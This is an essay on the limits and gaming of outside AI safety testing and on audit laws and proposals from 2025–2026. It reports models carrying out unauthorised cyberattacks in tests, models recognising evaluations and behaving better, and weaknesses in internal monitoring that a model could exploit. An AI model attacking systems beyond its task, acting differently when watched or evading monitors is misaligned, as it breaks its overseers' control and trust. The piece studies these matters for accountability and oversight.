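In April 2025 Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard whose visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. The version that came second was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. LMArena later added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

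Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which counts against an intention to deceive. But LMArena was right that Meta should have made this much clearer, because most readers would assume that an advertised score belongs to the advertised product.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before the release. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will report an inflated one, even if it does nothing else to raise it. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above the true level, which a reader could easily mistake for higher quality. LMArena disputed parts of the paper.

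The leaderboard measures people's preferences rather than safety. A developer could likewise give safety testers the version of its model that looks safest, although no developer is publicly known to have done so. The testers might not find out unless they repeated the test on the released model.

A developer could also withhold its strongest model from assessors. Two assessments from 2026 did cover internal models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the company's models as of 15 July, including the most capable one, "Model 2", which was then in use only inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. All four companies gave the evaluators their most capable internal models, though outsiders still have to take a developer's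 word that it has nothing stronger.

### Which safeguards are on

Testers who want to learn what a model is able to do need its safeguards off, because a refusal would hide the ability. Testing whether a criminal could get the same help from the public product requires leaving the safeguards on.

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it with its classifiers switched off, to see what it would attempt if nothing stopped it. Classifiers are programs that screen a model's activity and block forbidden actions. Several AI systems had recently attacked real computers during security tests, although they had been told only to complete the test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI used other language models to simulate the whole environment, so that nothing the tested model did had real effects. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised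 attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

Tests of hacking ability are normally run with safeguards off, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms. This makes the tests harder to game, since a developer that wanted its model to look harmless would prefer to keep safeguards such as classifiers on. But these tests don't measure how well the classifiers work.

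No developer is publicly known to have given testers stricter safeguards than its customers get. But a developer can be wrong about its own safeguards. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to limit help with chemical and biological weapons had a gap that the company failed to notice for 11 months. During those months, anyone who assumed the classifier was fully working, including Anthropic, would have underestimated the risk.

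### How long the testers have

The Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing staff and outsiders familiar with the tests. One person who had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. The sources blamed competition, which would explain the hurry without any intent to hide flaws, but a rushed test can miss the same flaws as one deliberately kept short.

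That month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and had given the model only simple tools, so the model might be capable of more than the tests had shown.

A later test by Britain's AISI, in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network, suggests how much time can matter. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished, but that its median time was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, at least half of those successes would have counted as failures. A reader told only that the model had usually failed might have thought the network was too hard for it.

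The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had a median of 15.4 hours. AISI tested a version of it from 10 to 13 November 2026, shortly before its release. Four days were enough because the model kept succeeding, but a clean result after such a short test would have been much weaker evidence.

### What else the testers can see

A tester who can only type questions into a model sees just its answers. A tester with more access may also see the model's raw reasoning (the working it writes before answering), the developer's own test results, or records of how staff use the model. The four companies in METR's pilot study supplied raw reasoning, which sometimes lets a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it didn't try.

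Evaluators have openly acknowledged working with limited material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said before giving their conclusions that they had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". They tested nothing themselves, so they would probably have missed any problem the internal version left out.

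Developers can overlook problems in their own records even when they aren't trying to hide them. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases where its models had broken into real systems. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected some of them to the internet. The search found three incidents. In August, staff collecting records to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

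Anthropic discovered the fourth incident itself while preparing to give METR access. Outside access can therefore be useful before the outsiders have read anything. But, as this case shows, they could do little if the developer alone decided which records to hand over. Anthropic's first list was incomplete, and nobody outside the company could have noticed.

### Who does the testing

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw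 from the audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke.

METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research (METR 2026). Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. But Gyges's point about authority doesn't depend on whether METR is honest, because METR could do little more than complain if Anthropic stopped inviting it.

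A government body like AISI has fewer such ties, but its choice of models can still limit what readers learn. By December 2026, AISI had published results from its hardest network only for OpenAI's models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says AISI expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, nobody can use that network to tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually good at hacking or just the first that AISI tried.

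There is no documented case of a developer choosing an evaluator because it expected a lenient result. Such a motive would be hard to prove, just as it is when a company accepts the cheapest bid for a penetration test.

### What reaches the public

Developers often let reviewers read more than the public can. For its March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that the public version lacked. Reviewers with this access can tell readers whether the missing material would change their minds, if the developer lets them publish.

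The terms of outside reviews vary, even between reviews of the same document. Anthropic could veto publication of the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR made only small changes in response to the company's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. METR had extensive private data as well as the internal report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the removed material.

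The second arrangement is better for readers because if a reviewer is allowed to mention cuts and mentions none, there probably weren't any that mattered. In the November review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The October review covered a different subject, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show how much the extra access helped.

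Published reviews are also a selected sample. Several criticise Anthropic, which is good evidence that the company doesn't block every unwelcome one. But readers can't tell from published reviews how many others a developer has vetoed, because the public doesn't learn of a vetoed review unless someone discloses it.

Governments withhold results too. The Wired article *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (Knight, 2025) describes an exercise in October 2024 in which teams tested AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave. NIST, which had helped to organise the exercise, wrote a report but didn't publish it. Anonymous sources told Wired that the report was one of several AI documents held back for fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Nothing in their account suggests that a developer asked for the report to be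 withheld.

### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

The October review is the best example of how a withheld finding affects a reader's judgement. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. In its previous report, it had called the risk "very low".

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

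This agreement is much less comforting than it sounds. If the risk is low because safeguards are good, it may stay low as models improve, but if it is low because models are weak, it will rise as they become more capable. A method that can't detect the rise will keep producing the same reassuring result.

The disagreement was partly about Anthropic's systems for monitoring what its models do inside the company. The internal report included examples that the public report left out, and these led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all the public evidence would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

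Anthropic may have had good reason to leave the examples out. A detailed list of what the monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them, possibly including a misbehaving model that came across it. Banking regulators keep reports of simulated attacks private for a similar reason. The public version also has a section on the limits of the monitoring, so Anthropic didn't present the monitoring as flawless.

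Whatever the motive, the omission made the monitoring look better than it was. The review corrected this without revealing the examples, by stating which way they had moved a well-informed opinion. Readers could not have known this otherwise. Anthropic could have vetoed that correction but did not, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to mislead.

### The British test of December 2026

AISI's December test had many artificial conditions, but the institute published them with the result. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find, and it followed many of the recommended practices for defence.

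GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A model that sometimes fails could still succeed in 12 runs out of 12, but if its true success rate were below 78%, it would do so less than 5% of the time.

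AISI disclosed that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, that nobody was actively defending the network, and that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than intended. All three made the attack easier, so the result does not show that a customer with a GPT-6.2 Astra subscription could do the same to a real company with an alert security team.

The result is good evidence for a narrower claim, that the models can find their own way through a hardened network without human help. Of the three conditions, the set-up error weakens this claim most, because getting the first foothold is part of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI reported the error, so a sceptical reader can give the result less weight. Without that disclosure, the 12 successes would have looked more impressive but been less useful as evidence, because readers could not have allowed for the error.

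The test conditions also made it harder for OpenAI's models to look safe. A model looks safe in a test of dangerous abilities when it fails, and a developer hoping for failure would have wanted active defenders and less time. OpenAI had no obvious reason to hope for failure, because it had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, and AISI's result supported that rating. The test is a good example of disclosure, but it shows little about how a developer behaves when an outside result contradicts its public position.

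GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are the closest thing to a clean result in the exercise. They are stronger evidence than failures usually are because the model had so much help.

### Pressure on testers inside companies

Published reviews can't show what managers say to testers in private, but the interviews for *Organization Matters* come closer to doing so. Three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or did related work. The interviewees included employees of technology companies, two outsourced testers, several university researchers and a product manager. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

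One of the outsourced testers said his boss suggested that the red team should not be too harsh on the defenders. On the fifth day of the exercise, the boss hinted that the team had to let them win, because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. This is the clearest account of deliberate gaming in AI red-teaming, since it includes both an instruction and a motive.

The other outsourced tester had attacked weather-prediction software. His team generated false disaster reports, broke into the system behind the software and paused the sensors that supplied the AI. Managers at first thought the fake reports might be useful for promotion on social media, but then became furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers. He also said several managers had hinted that his team's approach was "unsustainable", which sounds more like annoyance than caution.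 Still, ordering the team to stop would have been a sensible precaution if people relied on those sensors, and it's unclear from the interview whether they did.

Late testing helps to explain the pressure. Eleven participants said testing began only after the software was complete, and four said it came just before public release. A serious design flaw found at that stage means expensive rework and a missed launch. An engineer who tested a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up said the first results fell short of Apple's app store requirements, and that colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

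Other limits came from an interest in compliance. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see if the chatbot would produce them. A clean result on such a test means that the chatbot avoided those terms, but it could still give dangerous advice in other words, which the test doesn't check for. An engineer at a shopping platform said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry because regulators were then unlikely to single it out.

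Some organisations limited what testers tried, apparently without noticing. The same outside expert recalled a manager telling testers to use their imaginations instead of methods already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed those. A test should check that assumption, since a real attacker would try known methods first. Red teams could also be weak. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns.

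The study shows that such pressure exists but not how common it is. The researchers recruited through social media and personal referrals, quoted some participants far more than others, and did not name the employers. Only two people described interference meant to help the defenders, and both worked for outsourcing firms. Nothing ties the accounts to the companies that build the most advanced models. The accounts are still credible because the testers gained nothing by admitting that their own work had been compromised.

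### How closely the methods match

The table sets each way of gaming a security test beside its nearest counterpart in AI.

| Method in security testing | Nearest AI counterpart | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removed systems, such as a server unplugged for the week of a penetration test | The developer submits a different version from the one it releases | Strong for Meta on a public leaderboard, though Meta had disclosed it; no case found in a safety test |
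| Narrowed scope, as in Britain's CHECK tests and US military cyber exercises | Testers get little time or access, or look only for listed words | Strong that limits exist, because evaluators report them; weak on motive |
| Tip-off, as at the Y-12 plant in 2003 | The developer warns staff who watch for misuse, or the model recognises the test | No documented warning to staff; evaluators and developers treat recognition as a real concern |
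| Overruled outcome, as in Millennium Challenge 2002 | Managers halt a successful attack or want the defenders to win | Moderate to weak: two unnamed testers in *Organization Matters*, no documents |
| Withheld finding, such as one a penetration tester delivers only by word of mouth | The developer leaves evidence of weaknesses out of its public report | Strong that it happened, from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues; no evidence of intent to mislead |

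The evidence of limits on outside AI testing is strongest where developers or evaluators have disclosed them. In the security cases, much of the evidence came from investigators who could demand documents and interview witnesses. No comparable body has investigated a suspicious AI test, so the lack of proven gaming is only weak evidence that developers don't do it.

Of the ways to game a penetration test, tipping off the defenders has the weakest parallel in AI testing. A developer nearly always knows in advance about a pre-release test because it has to supply the model. But this doesn't make the model more alert, so advance notice matters mainly in the few AI tests that include the company's staff.

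Majumdar and colleagues think AI red-teaming is too narrow and should cover the products, users and institutions around a model. They want it to begin when a company decides whether it needs AI at all, and to continue through design, data collection and release until the system is retired. They say testing a system that is already built comes too late for much of this, and the Chinese interviews support them on the timing.

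Their proposal would do little about gaming, however. Majumdar and colleagues see red-teaming as a collaborative exercise in which staff ask what could lead to failure and no one is blamed for mistakes. People are more likely to admit a weakness then. But a red team that works so closely with developers can't also provide independent evidence for a customer or regulator. In the interviews, one researcher also warned that testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws where the defenders expected them.

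Tests are sometimes narrow for reasons other than wanting a good result. Majumdar and colleagues note, for example, that most testing is in English. A test that finds no problems in English is poor evidence of how a model behaves in Tamil.

### Where anyone can check, and where nobody can

Outsiders can check claims about a released AI model more easily than they can check the results of a penetration test. A bank's customers can't legally attack it to verify its test results, but anyone can question a released chatbot. If a developer reports that its model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, thousands of people can try to prove it wrong on the first day. For example, because the ordinary version of Meta's model was available to download, LMArena could rank it separately and expose the 30-place gap on its leaderboard.

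Users' ability to check a developer's claims limits gaming most when the claims concern behaviour that ordinary users can see. Users of a hosted model can test it only with its safeguards on, so they can't easily check a claim about what it would do without them. They also lack the means to repeat the harder tests, such as one run on a network that took specialists five months to build.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than in normal use. In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) cautioned that such awareness might weaken the results of tests of a model's intentions. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. As with a tip-off, the subject of the test behaves unusually well, but the developer need not have done or intended anything. Changing the testers or keeping the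 date secret won't prevent this if the clue is in the test itself.

The public cannot check unreleased models, how companies use models internally, or the private systems that monitor them. Some of the gravest risks in Anthropic's and METR's reports arise in these areas. On 22 October 2026 METR announced that a pilot stress test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports. Customers could not have found them because they never interact with the monitoring system, and the testers needed OpenAI to give them access.

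## Rules and proposals for independent AI testing

METR could test OpenAI's internal monitoring only because OpenAI gave it access. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires AI developers to admit outside testers. A test is harder to game if someone other than the developer decides who the testers are, which version they attack, when they test and what the public learns. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU make or approve several of these decisions for banks, but AI developers still make nearly all of them themselves.

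### The rules in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, and another bill is before New York's legislature. All four apply mainly to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | Status | Outside assessment | Assessor's access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developer describes how it uses outsiders | No rule | Developer says how far outsiders were involved |
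| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Developer describes how it uses outsiders | No rule | Developer says how far outsiders were involved |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance with the law | All materials reasonably necessary | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| New York A. 11636 | Bill introduced on 29 July 2026 | Annual check that the developer follows its own safety framework | All materials reasonably necessary | Auditor publishes a summary within 60 days |

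According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require third-party testing. When the developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments. It could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a document to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

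The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same wording on outsiders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither law sets a minimum time for testing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the New York bill originally required outside auditors, and that legislators dropped audits from the final laws in both states.

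Illinois kept the audit requirement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an auditor will have to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe its own methods and disclose any conflicts of interest. This is a big step, but the audit checks compliance with, among other things, a framework the developer wrote itself, so a developer that promised very little testing could pass. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

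In the EU, the AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most capable models. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, adds a commitment to outside evaluation. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that companies that sign must have independent external evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code or that they could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant company a reason not to look very hard for one.

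On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out audits the law covers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary federal review of new frontier models (Latham & Watkins).

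### The January 2026 auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for stronger independent testing. Miles Brundage also led the 2018 report that urged developers to adopt red-teaming. Some of his co-authors on the 2026 paper work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test or insure AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, much as penetration testers benefit from demand for wider test scopes.

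Under one proposal, outside experts with deep access to non-public information would check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would examine the whole company, because a finding about one model can be correct but misleading. A developer's main chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined. Or the developer may keep the same model but add a tool or relax a filter after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the product.

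Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe their cost estimates as loose.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Independence | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Questions to several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | Most of what the company says |
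| 2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings; decision records; staff interviews | Accreditation; income from several clients; waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| 3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several auditors, whom the developer does not pay | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
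| 4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus short-notice inspections of buildings and hardware | Separate teams that share no dependencies; probably government involvement | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the designers |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count an early METR review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic, for which the reviewers did no testing themselves, would rank no higher than level 1. Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 would be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if large investments began soon.

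Illinois can fine a developer that fails to have the audit done up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The maximum first fine is about what a level 2 audit might cost, though a compliance audit may be cheaper and most developers would also want to avoid the bad publicity.

### What the proposal borrows from other industries

The proposal adopts two practices from penetration testing. Testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses instead of working through a checklist, and flaws are repaired as the work goes on, so that the audit isn't a single pass-or-fail event. These are the right practices to copy, but penetration testing is a poor model for independence, as the complaints about narrow CHECK scopes suggest.

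Brundage and colleagues draw their lessons about independence mainly from financial auditing, which shows that outsiders can review very sensitive records. Their main warning is the failures at Enron and Wirecard, which they use to illustrate what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors could easily end up in the same position, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting a company certify its own work.

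The auditors, not the developer, would choose the measures and criteria for each test. They would work in a secure environment where the developer could not watch or influence them, so it could not train a model on the test. This resembles the barrier between planners and defenders that inspectors proposed at Y-12. The proposal cites government-run laboratories that test car emissions as a precedent, though some carmakers have cheated on laboratory tests. Even in a secure environment, the model could still recognise the test.

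### A developer that deceives its auditor

Brundage and colleagues distinguish error from fraud, as financial auditors do. A level 1 or 2 audit may catch honest mistakes and sloppy practice, and a level 2 audit may also catch cherry-picked results. Neither is likely to catch a developer that hides a model or falsifies records.

Level 3 would tackle this partly through compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. Training a large model occupies many chips for a long time. If auditors know how many chips a company has and can compare their use with its declared projects, a large unexplained gap suggests an undeclared model. The method depends on complete records, so level 4 adds logs that reveal tampering, physical tests of sample chips, rewards for whistleblowers and a red team that attacks the verification system itself.

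A company could also refuse to hand something over. The proposal borrows a rule from financial auditing standards that auditors should draw an adverse conclusion when a refusal has no adequate justification. Auditors could apply this rule at any level with little effort, but it doesn't help when they don't know the material exists, as with the records of a fourth security incident that Anthropic itself had overlooked.

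The proposal would therefore protect the public from a dishonest developer only at the two levels that did not yet exist when it was published. The proposal states this plainly, but readers of an audit may not notice. It mentions an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit guarantees that there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. A press release saying that a model "passed an independent audit" would create the same gap unless it stated the audit's level.

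### What each safeguard can establish

Level 2 auditors would use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one the public gets. They could ask both models the same questions many times and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the models are different. This would expose a developer that gave testers a safer version, provided that the testers used an ordinary account to question the public one. A match would not prove that the public product is as safe as the one tested, because the developer could be using the same model with weaker filters. The check would not work for a model that only employees use, because there is no public version to compare.

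**A right to publish.** If the evaluator can publish without permission, the developer can't suppress an unfavourable report. Illinois leaves publication and redaction to the developer. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would have the auditor publish the summary and let state officials inspect the full report. The auditor would also say whether the developer's public statements about risk were inconsistent with the findings. Such a check might have revealed METR's October finding that Anthropic's public report made its monitoring look better than it was.

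Confidentiality rules can keep auditors from correcting false public claims. A 2025 draft of California's AB 1405, which the state Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, let auditors disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as a court order or an official inquiry. Under such a rule, an auditor who knew from confidential records that a public claim was false might have to wait for a regulator to ask before saying so.

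**Protection for uninvited testers.** People who attack a released model without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Brundage and colleagues want legal "safe harbors" for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice. These would bring in testers the developer didn't choose, and any failure they found would be real evidence. A lack of findings would be hard to interpret, because nobody would know how many people had tried or how hard. The whistleblower rules in Illinois protect only certain employees, not outside researchers.

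Illinois forbids developers to tie any payment to what the auditor finds, and the New York bill would do the same. This removes the most direct financial incentive to report favourable results, but the auditor may still fear losing next year's contract. Level 3 would address this by having someone other than the developer pay the auditor. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their laws, and a similar levy could pay for audits. Even an unpaid evaluator may hold back criticism if it needs the developer's goodwill to get access again.

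**Unannounced retests.** A surprise test after release shows whether the developer's safeguards are still as strong as they were in the first test. The TSA saw the value of this when outside testers repeated its airport tests and screeners did worse. A retest of a public AI model can be completely covert because the tester looks like any other customer. Testing anything else would require auditors to enter the company at short notice, which the proposal reserves for level 4. Lower levels would rely on automatic monitoring of fast-changing features, reviews after major releases or incidents, and a deeper assessment of management once or twice a year. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse when the conditions behind them change.

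If an evaluator lists every restriction on a test, readers can narrow the conclusion to what the test supports. Illinois will require audit reports to describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. These reports would be more useful if they also listed what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Disclosure takes almost no effort, and it reveals no secrets if the evaluator describes the restrictions in general terms. But it doesn't make a weak test stronger, and evaluators can't disclose limits they don't know about.

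### Objections and replies

Not all developers oppose outside audits. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both of California's September laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. But outside audits face serious practical objections.

One objection to independent testing is that auditors could leak trade secrets or the model itself. This worry is fair because thieves have already stolen research from at least two frontier developers, and an auditor who works for several competitors is an attractive target. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show their secrets to financial auditors and possible buyers. Auditors can work on the developer's premises, use monitored devices or divide the material so that nobody sees all of it. Illinois will let developers restrict copying and even note-taking. Such limits are legitimate if the audit report discloses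 them, though an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of documents.

A published report could also help someone build a weapon or evade a safeguard. The usual proposal is to publish a summary and give the full version to the company's board and, where appropriate, to a regulator. That works only if some public body can read the full version, which the Illinois law doesn't guarantee.

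The delay caused by audits is a harder objection to answer. A level 2 audit takes months, while AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra shortly before its release. A developer that waits for its auditor may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the audit may be out of date within weeks. The best remedy in the proposal is to audit slow-changing matters, such as who can stop a release, on a regular schedule, so that there is less to examine when a new model appears. Requiring audits of every leading developer would also remove the advantage of skipping them. Some delay would remain, because a very quick test can't provide much reassurance.

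There are also too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool considerably at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to delay audits until 2030 so that the auditing industry could grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that specialists form teams under a lead auditor, and they want a public body to accredit auditors and remove bad ones from its register. A register keeps out incompetent firms, but it may worsen the shortage at first.

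The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's September laws, arguing that separate state rules would add to a patchwork while national and international standards were still developing. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The patchwork argument supports a single national standard but is not an objection to audits, and the Illinois law lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard if the state agency approves it.

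### Which safeguards have been tried on AI

Testers have more experience with the safeguards that help honest developers and evaluators communicate than with those meant to catch dishonest ones.

| Safeguard | Use with AI so far | Experience elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the tested model is the released one | LMArena ranked Meta's two versions separately, after the release | CBEST and TIBER-EU largely avoid the problem by testing live systems |
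| Right to publish | Partial: METR could say in November 2026 whether Anthropic had removed anything | Inspectors general and GAO publish their own findings |
| Protection for uninvited testers | Public contests such as DEF CON, where developers gave permission | Companies pay outsiders who report security flaws |
| Payment that does not depend on the result | Required in Illinois from 2028 | Financial auditing, with some notorious failures |
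| Unannounced retests | Possible for any public model; no known surprise inspections inside a developer | An outside contractor repeated the TSA's local airport tests in 2015 |
| Disclosure of limits | AISI's December 2026 report on its simulated network | TIBER-EU attestations name functions that nobody tested |
| Secure testing environment | Anthropic and AISI tried one, on small systems that were not in commercial use | Companies use similar arrangements when they negotiate mergers |
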